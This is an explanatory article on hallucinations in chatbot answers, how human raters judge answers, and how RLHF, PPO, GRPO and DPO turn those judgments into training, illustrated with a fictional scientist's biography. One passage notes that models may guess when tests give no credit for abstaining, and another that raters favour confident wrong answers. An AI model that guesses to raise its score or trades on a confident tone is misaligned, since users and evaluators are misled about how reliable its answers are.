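# Human feedback and fact-checking of AI-generated text: how they are done and where they fall short

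## How a chatbot's answer is made and what can be wrong with it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions by running a language model, a program that developers first train to continue text and then tune to respond to requests. Human feedback is part of the tuning. People judge the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what those people preferred. Fact-checking compares the claims in a finished answer with evidence. Both jobs are harder than they look because a language model can produce false statements that read as clearly and confidently as true ones. Researchers call these hallucinations, which *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models".

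### The stages of training

The first stage, pretraining, uses a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text in a fitting way. It is still a poor assistant, though. If a user asks a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

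Developers therefore fine-tune it by continuing its training on requests paired with good responses. Raters then compare two or more answers to the same request, and developers use their choices to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices, then tune the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

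Companies give only an outline of how they train their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions pretraining on web text, other datasets and text from other models, then "post-training and fine-tuning", and adds that crowd workers help with "preference selection". More detail is available for open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes three stages of base training, then fine-tuning on examples, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The steps and their order vary between models. *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of six open models before and after tuning, lists one model, Apertus 1.5, that went through reinforcement learning before preference tuning, and a variant of Olmo 3 that skipped fine-tuning on examples.

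Many chatbots can also search the web while answering. The search adds the text of the pages it finds to the model's input, and the model continues from there. The model itself doesn't change. This helps most with facts that the training text hardly covers, but the answer then depends on those pages as well. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes how Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

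### Why true and false sentences read alike

Pretraining does not label sentences as true or false. The model gets examples of fluent language and adjusts to their overall pattern. This is enough for much of language, including spelling and grammar, which follow rules that appear in almost every document. But a model can't work out a person's birthday from a rule. It can learn from a million other biographies that a date follows "was born on" and what format the date takes, but those biographies don't indicate the right date for this person. The model still supplies a date, and the sentence is as well formed as any other because the training text teaches sentence construction thoroughly.

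In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind OpenAI's account, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since the birthday is in autumn.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) also give a lower bound for this effect in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They assume the training text has no errors and consider only facts that follow no pattern. In that simplified setting, they prove that a pretrained model's hallucination rate on these facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

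The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 sightings in a bird-watcher's log are of species that appear in it only once, roughly one in five of the next sightings should be of a species that isn't in the log yet. Likewise, the number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many more are missing from it. A model that guesses a missing birthday can pick from 364 wrong dates and one right one. It could avoid such errors by always answering "I don't know", but pretraining rewards output that resembles the training text, and that answer repeated every time would not. The bound therefore applies to well-calibrated models, meaning that answers they give a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Pretraining tends to produce such models, but later tuning can change their calibration.

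Models are therefore most likely to get rarely mentioned facts wrong, and most of the direct evidence supports this. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found that a model's accuracy on a question rises with the number of relevant documents in its pretraining text, and that this dependence is weaker when the model can retrieve documents.

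Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, ran a larger test on newer models. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 scientific papers and asked for the authors. They used a paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often the training text mentions it. Their error rate is the share of wrong or missing names among all the distinct names in the true list and the model's list combined. If a paper has four authors and the model gives four names, two of them right, the error rate is four out of six. For papers with at most two citations, the error rate exceeded 98% for all three models. For the most cited papers, it fell to about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude. Papers with at most two citations are common, making up 37% of the 1.92 million papers from which the researchers drew their sample.

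These error rates don't describe a current assistant, because the prompt demanded names and offered no way to decline, and the models had no web search. In a second experiment, GPT-4o had to pick the right author list out of four. It scored 79% on the least cited papers, after a correction for lucky guesses. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model often holds the information but fails to retrieve it when it has to produce the names itself. Weaker cues probably account for part of the score, since accuracy dropped when the wrong lists contained a real collaborator of the first author, though it stayed far above chance.

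*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested whether models attach the correct standard code to a medical term. It found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a concept was and how often models made up a code for it. This is weak evidence against the general pattern, because the study measured how common the concept was in the test data, which may differ a lot from the training text.

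Models also make errors because their training text contains plenty of falsehoods, and they reproduce some of them. A model can also produce a common association instead of a correct but rarer one, even when it has the relevant knowledge. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) discusses this failure.

The later stages of training remove many errors, partly by teaching models to abstain (decline to answer). One reason some errors remain may be that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score. Progress is also uneven. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 hallucinates factual claims slightly more than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall. This can happen if the newer model declines less often, since the extra attempts add both right and wrong answers.

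### What can be wrong with an answer

Some studies use "hallucination" only for false statements about the world, while others also use it for departures from a document that the user supplied. It helps to distinguish five problems.

A factual error is a false statement presented as fact. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives an example in which a chatbot, asked for three important inventions of the twentieth century, lists the airplane, the automobile and the "chromoflare device", which supposedly made colour transitions in electronic displays possible. No such device exists. The automobile is also wrong, since Carl Benz patented his in 1886, but this more ordinary mistake is easy to miss, and the annotation on the example mentions only the device.

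An answer is unfaithful if it disagrees with the source it is meant to be based on. Suppose a user pastes in a council notice that a bridge will close for three weeks, and the chatbot's summary gives three months. The summary is unfaithful even if the notice has a misprint and the bridge really will close for three months.

*CiteAudit* (2026) defines an invented citation as a reference that looks plausible but matches no valid scholarly record. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles, with dates of 2002, 2005 and 2007. All three suited a computer scientist with his interests, but none was the title of his actual dissertation, which dates from 2001. Anyone who copied one into a bibliography would have cited a work that doesn't exist.

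An answer can mislead by leaving something out even when every sentence in it is true, which makes the error hard for a checker to catch. For example, an answer might say that a drug halves the risk of an illness but not that the risk was two in 10,000 to begin with. *HAD* (2025), which sorts hallucinations into types, counts omitting key details as one way of presenting facts incorrectly.

Finally, an answer can be out of date. Nineteen countries used the euro until Croatia adopted it in January 2023. A test example in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* marks "19" as an error and gives 20 as the correct number, but that also became outdated when Bulgaria joined in January 2026. Every model's training text stops at some date (May 2026 for Claude Opus 5), and without a search the model has no information about anything later.

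### One biography, three readers

An invented case makes it easier to follow what happens to an answer after the model has produced it. Edda Kvarnholt is a fictional scientist. A user asks a chatbot who she was, and the chatbot returns ten short claims:

1. Edda Kvarnholt was a chemist.
2. She grew up in Gothenburg.
3. Her father kept a lighthouse.
4. She studied at Uppsala University.
5. She completed her doctorate in 1949.
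6. She worked on the pigments of cold-water algae.
7. She directed a marine laboratory.
8. She wrote a textbook on seaweed.
9. She received the Sundmark Medal.
10. She died in 1998.

Eight of these are true in the example. The fifth gives the wrong date for her doctorate, which she completed in 1953. The ninth is false because the medal exists but she never received it. Both errors are plausible given the rest of the biography, since scientists of her generation did complete doctorates around 1949, and people who run laboratories and write textbooks do win medals.

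A rater is someone a developer pays or recruits to judge answers for training or evaluation. The rater might see this biography next to a second one and record which is better, judging each answer as a whole, including how clear, complete and accurate it is. The rater doesn't have to correct anything. The choice is added to a large collection of similar choices and affects what the model later produces for other people.

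The fact-checker has the narrower job of testing each claim against evidence. One document from the university is enough to check the date of the doctorate. Checking the medal takes more work. No archive has a record that Kvarnholt did not win it, so the checker needs a list of recipients and has to be confident that it is complete. Some errors also require a specialist. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), researchers assessed AI answers about their own papers and found problems that included subtle misstatements of chronology and method, which an outsider could easily miss.

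Users, by far the largest group, have to decide whether to rely on the answer. Shao cites a survey in which at least 46% of Americans reported using AI tools to look for information. The two errors don't matter to a user who only wants to know what field Kvarnholt worked in, but someone writing the text for a memorial plaque might have the false claim about the medal engraved on it. Neither user knows that two of the ten claims are false, let alone which two. How much checking is worthwhile depends on what they want the answer for.

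## Collecting human judgments of answers

Anyone collecting human judgments of chatbot answers must decide which questions to put to the chatbot, who will judge the answers, what the judges should look for and how they will record it. These choices all affect whether anyone notices an error like Edda Kvarnholt's medal. Two projects published their procedures in detail. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors judged answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger effort at the chip maker Nvidia, which produced 40,476 openly available comparisons.

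### Questions and answers to judge

Questions from real users are the natural choice because the chatbot will have to answer similar ones. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the model. They removed near-duplicates and used at most 200 questions from any one person, so that a few heavy users couldn't dominate. They had no user questions for the first model, so they asked the raters to invent tasks. Wang and colleagues sampled questions from two public collections of chatbot conversations, choosing them to cover a range of topics, difficulty levels and languages.

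Raters had to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, along with anything that needed information from after July 2024. A rater with no medical training could only have guessed at the medical answers, but the data therefore contains no direct judgments on topics where an error could do serious harm.

Researchers who want to study serious cases can write the questions themselves. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote questions combining three levels of clinical severity with three levels of how openly the user describes the problem. They put the questions to four chatbots and had three psychiatrists rate the 360 answers.

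### Who does the rating

Crowd workers, who do small tasks on websites such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, are quick to hire. Organisers often select them by approval rate, the share of their earlier tasks that clients accepted. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) required a rate of at least 95%. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, required 100% and English as a first language. A high approval rate suggests that a worker is conscientious, but it isn't evidence that they know a specialist subject such as chemistry.

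Contractors stay on a project for longer, so it makes sense to screen and train them. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well candidates agreed with the researchers on which answers were better and which passages were sensitive, then answered raters' questions in a shared chat room during the work. The screened raters agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, hired from the same firms without screening, agreed on 77.3%. There is no sign that screening made the rankings more consistent, but it may still have been worthwhile because much of it tested sensitivity to offensive content.

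Specialists can judge content that other raters can't. Nvidia's collection of human judgments involved more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. They needed a relevant degree to rate science answers and experience as software engineers to rate code. Practising professionals such as psychiatrists know even more about their own field, but they are expensive, and a study may have only a handful.

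Developers can also ask ordinary users to vote. On public sites such as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and picks one. Unlike hired raters, these voters know what they meant by the question. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had to infer this from the wording and may have got it wrong. But a user who asks about a person they have never heard of may not notice a wrong date, and they don't have to look it up before voting.

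### Instructions, time and pay

Raters need instructions for what to do when good qualities conflict. The InstructGPT raters judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. While they were producing training data, the researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, they were usually to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, but to prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful and the subject wasn't a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. The model therefore learned from judgments that gave truthfulness a lower priority than the final evaluation did. Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in training would have required deciding when the model should refuse a request, which they left to later work.

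Raters also need to know whether they may look things up. The guidelines for Nvidia's collection allow raters to check facts with a public search engine, but not to use sources behind a paywall or copy anything from a chatbot. A rater could not check Kvarnholt's medal, for example, if the only list of winners were in a subscription archive. Hosking and colleagues went further and told the raters who were checking for errors to use Wikipedia or Google.

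Raters may not have time to follow such an instruction, though. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for errors, and median earnings were just over £13 an hour. At that rate, a rater had less than three minutes to read the question and both answers, check each answer for at least seven kinds of error and look up the facts. The Mechanical Turk workers in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* got one cent per comparison, so they would have had to finish one every 3.6 seconds to earn $10 an hour.

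Neither study varied the pay, so neither can show how much better the judgments would be if raters had more time. Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a survey, 17 agreed that their pay was fair, but that doesn't show that their judgments were accurate.

### Ways of recording a judgment

The simplest format is a pairwise comparison, where the rater picks the better of two answers. People often find this easier than scoring each answer. In Nvidia's project, the rater also recorded how much better the chosen answer was, on a six-step scale with no middle option. But a comparison only judges the answers relative to each other. If both biographies of Kvarnholt wrongly include the medal, the rater still has to prefer one, and the record doesn't show the error.

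Ranking more answers at once saves time because each ranking yields many pairwise comparisons. The InstructGPT raters ranked four to nine answers to each question. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give six and nine give 36.

A rating scale gives each answer its own score, for example from 1 to 7, so it can record that two answers are both bad. But people use the numbers differently. On the five-point scales that Jafari and colleagues used, psychiatrists differed by as much as 1.69 points. Rating habits can also differ between the firms that supply raters. In Nvidia's data, raters from one firm mostly chose "better", while those from the other stayed closer to the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first firm may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, though the second firm's raters also had different and possibly easier questions.

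With a rubric, the rater judges several qualities separately. Hosking and colleagues used ten yes-or-no questions, including whether the answer was factually incorrect, so that accuracy was recorded separately from style. Each extra item adds work for the rater, though. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) used six criteria for its automated grading but asked psychiatrists about only three (accuracy, completeness and safety) to avoid overwhelming them.

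Span marking is more precise because the rater highlights the exact words that are wrong, which in Kvarnholt's case would be "in 1949" and "received the Sundmark Medal". The developer then knows that the other eight claims passed. A written correction also supplies the right date, 1953, but takes the most effort. The InstructGPT contractors wrote complete example answers for fine-tuning, and Nvidia's raters wrote 50 to 250 words on each answer to justify its helpfulness score.

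The order of the questions may matter as well. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, some raters checked for specific errors before giving an overall score, and their scores matched the recorded errors more closely than those of raters who gave only an overall score. The researchers attribute this to priming. Part of the effect could also arise because the same person gave both judgments, so a rater who generally disliked an answer would score it lower and report more errors. Asking about errors first is still an easy precaution. Nvidia's raters scored five aspects of each answer, starting with correctness, before they recorded a preference.

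### Measuring agreement

One way to check raters' work is to slip in answers to a different question. When Hosking and colleagues did this, raters marked those answers down more than 97% of the time, which shows that most were paying attention but not that they were checking facts, since anyone can see that an answer is about the wrong subject. The more general method is to give the same answers to several raters and measure how often they agree.

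A simple percentage can mislead because raters would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose two raters compare pairs of answers and each picks the first answer half the time. They would agree on 50% of the pairs even if they chose at random. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

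Now suppose two raters mark single answers as correct or incorrect, and both call 90% of them correct. By chance they would both say "correct" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "incorrect" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), for a total of 82%. If they actually agree on 86%, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. This pair agrees more often than the first pair but has a much lower kappa. Out of 100 answers, each rater marks ten as incorrect, but they have only three of these in common. They disagree about 14 of the 17 answers that at least one of them marks as incorrect, so their ratings are of little use for finding errors.

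By the same formula, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's screened raters corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45 if chance agreement was about 50%. This is an approximation because the raters could also record ties.

Something like the second case occurs in practice. In *PsychAgent* (2026), two people scored counselling sessions and gave identical scores 74.2% of the time. Their weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.675. It fell to 0.546 for "perception", where most scores were near the top of the scale. When scores are bunched like this, small differences in the raters' strictness greatly affect kappa.

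Agreement also depends on what people are judging. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support answers on three qualities. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how much an answer soothed the user but 0.40 on how much it endorsed what the user had said. A single agreement figure for a whole project can hide differences of this size.

The ratings in Nvidia's collection agree very closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to careful recruitment and partly to processing the ratings afterwards. Three to five people judged each pair of answers. The researchers kept the three judgments closest to one another, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. This removes careless ratings, but it can also remove the best one. Suppose four raters compare the Kvarnholt biography with a duller one without errors, and all four prefer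 the first, three of them slightly. A fifth has looked up the medal and marks the second biography as better. The procedure keeps the three matching judgments, so the data records a slight preference for the biography with the errors.

Experts don't necessarily agree more than other raters. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study shared a rubric and had practised using it. The researchers measured agreement by intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when differences in scores come from the answers and close to 0 when they come from the raters or chance. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 that the researchers treat as the minimum. Disagreement was greatest on answers about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists gave consistent reasons for their scores, but they had different priorities, such as safety or keeping the person engaged,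 so an average of their scores would describe an approach that none of them holds.

Three people are too few to represent a profession, and how to respond to a person in distress is partly a question of values. Facts such as the date of Kvarnholt's doctorate can be looked up, so low agreement on them is more likely to mean that somebody hasn't checked.

When raters disagree because of individual quirks, averaging the scores of more raters gives a more reliable result. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) had eight to ten experts score each of a set of simulated counselling sessions. On four of five measures, the intraclass correlation was only 0.20 to 0.26 for a single expert but 0.79 to 0.84 for the panel average. The study treats the higher figures as descriptive because different experts rated different sessions. However, averaging can't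 remove an error that the raters share. If they all accept a false claim because it sounds plausible, they will agree with each other even though they are wrong.

### What sways raters

One such shared error is trusting a confident tone. To test this, Hosking and colleagues had five chatbots produce 1,500 answers by summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the chatbots to write assertively, cautiously, in simple language or in complex language, and a fifth set of answers had no such instruction. Separate groups of crowd workers scored the answers overall, checked them for errors, and rated their assertiveness and complexity. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers also checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

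| Style the chatbot was told to use | According to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers ranked the three styles by number of errors in the reverse of the researchers' order. They reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers and the most in the cautious ones. The researchers found the fewest errors in the cautious answers, partly because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

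These figures are rough. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three answers. They also knew what they were testing and concede that their own ratings aren't strictly unbiased. Part of the gap may arise because they used the most common of several crowd verdicts on each answer, so an error that only one person found didn't count. None of this easily explains why the crowd workers reported fewer errors as the tone became more assertive. The chatbots date from 2023, but the weakness is in the readers, and there is no obvious reason it would have gone away.

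The problem was hard to detect from the agreement figures. In an earlier part of the study, the crowd workers' agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a statistic similar to kappa, a level the researchers call good. Their agreement on whether the chatbot had refused to answer, which is easy to see at a glance, was 0.94.

The same part of the study used 900 answers to measure how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The people giving overall scores could use any criteria, so they may not have noticed the factual errors. General impressions also affected the error checks. Raters were more likely to call an answer factually incorrect when it belonged to a different question, even though its statements were no less true.

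Length and references can have a similar effect to confidence. For *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three academics from their own team score and comment on answers by ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat, in three rounds of ten, seven and six questions. Two other team members then analysed the results. The evaluators often treated long answers with many references as more credible, even when the links were broken or irrelevant. They also mixed up criteria, for instance marking an answer down for correctness because they wanted more detail. In the last round, one question asked what had changed in a UNESCO charter that doesn't exist. Gemini's answer contained both a statement that there was no such charter and a list of changes to it, and none of the three evaluators reported this.

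Oliveira and colleagues conclude that evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, but the design can't establish this because the type of question and the evaluation form changed between rounds along with the difficulty. The first round also left out the assessment of citations because of a mistake in preparing the materials. With three evaluators and no control group, the study is better read as a set of close observations. The observations are still worrying because the evaluators were academics who knew the purpose of the experiment.

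Asking raters to explain their judgments may not catch superficial ones. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people on Prolific chose between pairs of chatbot answers and justified their choices. Four times per person, the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. In 91% of the 200 swaps, the participant didn't object. One participant had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but after the swap praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

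The page showed only one answer at a time, so participants couldn't compare the two again, and some may have noticed the swap without mentioning it. Real rating projects also don't swap answers. But participants' explanations of swapped choices were about as long as their explanations of unswapped ones and took about as much time to write, so a supervisor couldn't have used length or writing time to tell them apart. Agreement between people on the original choices was also low, matching the existing labels for the same pairs only 56.1% of the time, when random choice would give about 50%.

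## Training a model on human judgments

A preference record only shows which answers raters liked, but developers want a chatbot that gives good answers to questions no rater has seen. RLHF therefore uses a second model, called the reward model, which learns to predict raters' choices and can then score new answers. Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT this way. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 prompts, trained the reward model on rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, and used another 31,000 prompts, without human labels, for the final tuning.

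### The reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. It takes in a question and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward, instead of a probability for every possible next token. InstructGPT's reward model had six billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), while the largest chatbot it helped to train had 175 billion. Using a smaller reward model saved computing, and training larger ones could be unstable.

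Raters supply choices rather than numbers, so developers need a formula that connects the two. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

The gap is the reward of A minus the reward of B, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. This S-shaped curve is the logistic function.

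| Reward gap | Predicted preference for A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Suppose the Kvarnholt biography with the false medal has a reward of 2.5, and a duller biography without errors has 1.5. The gap is 1, so the reward model predicts that 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, of raters would choose the biography with the false medal.

Training adjusts the rewards to reduce a loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what the rater actually chose:

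loss = −log(predicted probability of the rater's choice)

With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks the biography with the medal and 1.31 if the rater picks the other. If 73 out of 100 raters pick the first, the average loss is 0.58. A gap of 0 would give 0.69, and an overconfident gap of 3 would give 0.86. The loss is lowest when the predicted split matches the real one. But a single contractor judged most of the InstructGPT comparisons, so the reward model had to learn such frequencies from many similar pairs.

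When a rater ranks nine answers to a question, each answer appears in eight comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues found that if they shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted (fitted the quirks of its training examples) after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for each question together.

The formula uses only the gap between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would change nothing. Rewards are only relative, like the comparisons they are based on. The formula also gives each answer the same score for all raters. If half of the raters always want a short biography and the other half always want a long one, the best-fitting gap is 0, as if nobody cared about length.

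To test whether a reward model can predict the choices of new raters, Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. The model predicted 69.6% of the new raters' choices, compared with 72.4% for raters from the groups it had trained on. Its accuracy on new raters was close to the rate at which raters agreed with each other, so it did about as well as another rater would. None of these percentages measures whether the chosen answer was correct.

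### Reward minus a penalty

Researchers call the model they are tuning the policy. If they tuned it for reward alone, it could drift towards strange answers unlike any that raters had judged, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. So they keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model, and penalise the policy for moving away from it:

objective = average reward − β × divergence from the reference model

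The divergence used is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate it, developers generate answers with the policy, divide each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. Small changes add up over a long answer. If a biography has 200 tokens and each is 10% more probable under the policy than under the reference model, the logarithm of the ratio is about 19. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty for that answer is 0.38, so the change is worthwhile only if it adds more than 0.38 to the reward.

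The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to where it started, and the less it can change to raise its reward. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, people rated the models poorly when β was 0 or 2, and highest when it was around 0.01 to 0.02. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty also preserves variety, because without it the policy could settle on one high-scoring answer to each question.

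The penalty applies even when a change is an improvement. If the reference model almost always dates Kvarnholt's doctorate to 1949, a policy that switches to the correct 1953 is penalized just as it would be for a new mistake. The penalty also doesn't preserve every existing skill. InstructGPT's tuning made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, and raising β a hundredfold didn't fix this. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the tuning reversed most of the decline.

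### The best possible policy

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. For a single question, let p(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y, ref(y) the probability under the reference model, and r(y) the reward. The objective is the sum over all possible answers of

p(y) × [r(y) − β log(p(y)/ref(y))]

Now define a new set of probabilities:

best(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

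Z is whatever number makes these probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(best(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z. When this replaces r(y) in the objective, ref(y) cancels and leaves

objective = β log Z − β × (divergence of p from best)

The policy has no effect on Z. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the objective is highest when p equals best. The ideal policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

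This factor can be drastic. Suppose only two biographies of Kvarnholt are possible, and the reference model gives the version with the medal 40% of the time. Its reward is higher by 1, the gap at which 73% of raters would choose it. The ideal policy then depends on β as follows:

| β | Share of answers with the medal |
|---|---|
| 10 | 42% |
| 1 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% |

With a β of 0.1, what roughly three in four raters prefer becomes what practically every user gets. Real training stops well short of the ideal policy, and a real model has countless possible answers, but training still pushes in this direction. The formula also implies that an answer to which the reference model gives almost no probability stays rare unless its reward is much higher than the others, so this kind of tuning mostly selects among things the model could already produce.

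### PPO and GRPO

Developers can't simply calculate the ideal policy, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. They approach it by trial and error instead.

InstructGPT's developers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy answers a batch of questions, and the reward model scores each answer. Another network, the value function, estimates what score to expect. Training makes an answer's tokens more probable if it scores above the estimate and less probable if it scores below. "Proximal" refers to a limit on each update. With InstructGPT's setting of 0.2, raising a token's probability beyond 20% above its value before the update does not further improve the training objective, nor does lowering it beyond 20% below. Ouyang and colleagues ran 500 rounds of 512 answers each, or 256,000 answers in total.

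PPO is cumbersome because the developer has to run the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function together. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the value function. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and their average score serves as the expected one. As *ArrowGEV* (2026), a study that builds on GRPO to train models on video, sets out, each answer's advantage is

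(its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model attempts a maths problem four times and gets it right once, earning rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Training makes the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all four attempts are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems the model solves sometimes but not always.

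PPO and GRPO are methods for training a model to earn higher rewards. Either can use rewards from a reward model, an automatic check or any other source.

### Dropping the separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution for the ideal policy also works backwards. The rearranged formula above expresses the reward of an answer through the ideal policy, the reference model and Z. Z is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The gap between answers A and B is then

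gap = β × [log(best(A)/ref(A)) − log(best(B)/ref(B))]

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only this gap between the two answers' rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts the policy being trained in place of the best policy and trains it on the rater's choices with the same loss as a reward model. It needs no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't have to write any answers during training.

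With a β of 0.1, the two logarithms have to differ by 10 to predict a 73% preference. If both biographies are 200 tokens long, that difference arises when each token of the preferred one becomes about 2.5% more probable and each token of the rejected one about 2.5% less probable.

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate.

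They compared the methods on models of up to six billion parameters. In one test, the models summarised posts from the discussion site Reddit. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, each at its best setting. When people compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones in 36% of cases and PPO's did so in 26%.

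These results come from DPO's inventors, and the comparison with PPO was weaker in the dialogue test. They couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to do better than the untuned one, so in place of PPO they used the best of 128 answers, as scored by a reward model. The experiments are good evidence that DPO is easier to get working, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also gives as its main attraction, but they don't show which method is better for a very large model.

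A drawback of DPO is that its basic form learns only from answers already in the collection. In PPO, the reward model can score new answers as the policy changes, which helps if the scores are accurate but does harm if they aren't.

### What InstructGPT gained

Human feedback made people like the answers much more. Ouyang and colleagues' raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's input included examples of good responses. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Raters who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. Tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

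The evidence on truthfulness is more mixed. For tasks such as summarising a supplied text, raters found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. These figures measure whether the answers stuck to the supplied text, which may itself be wrong.

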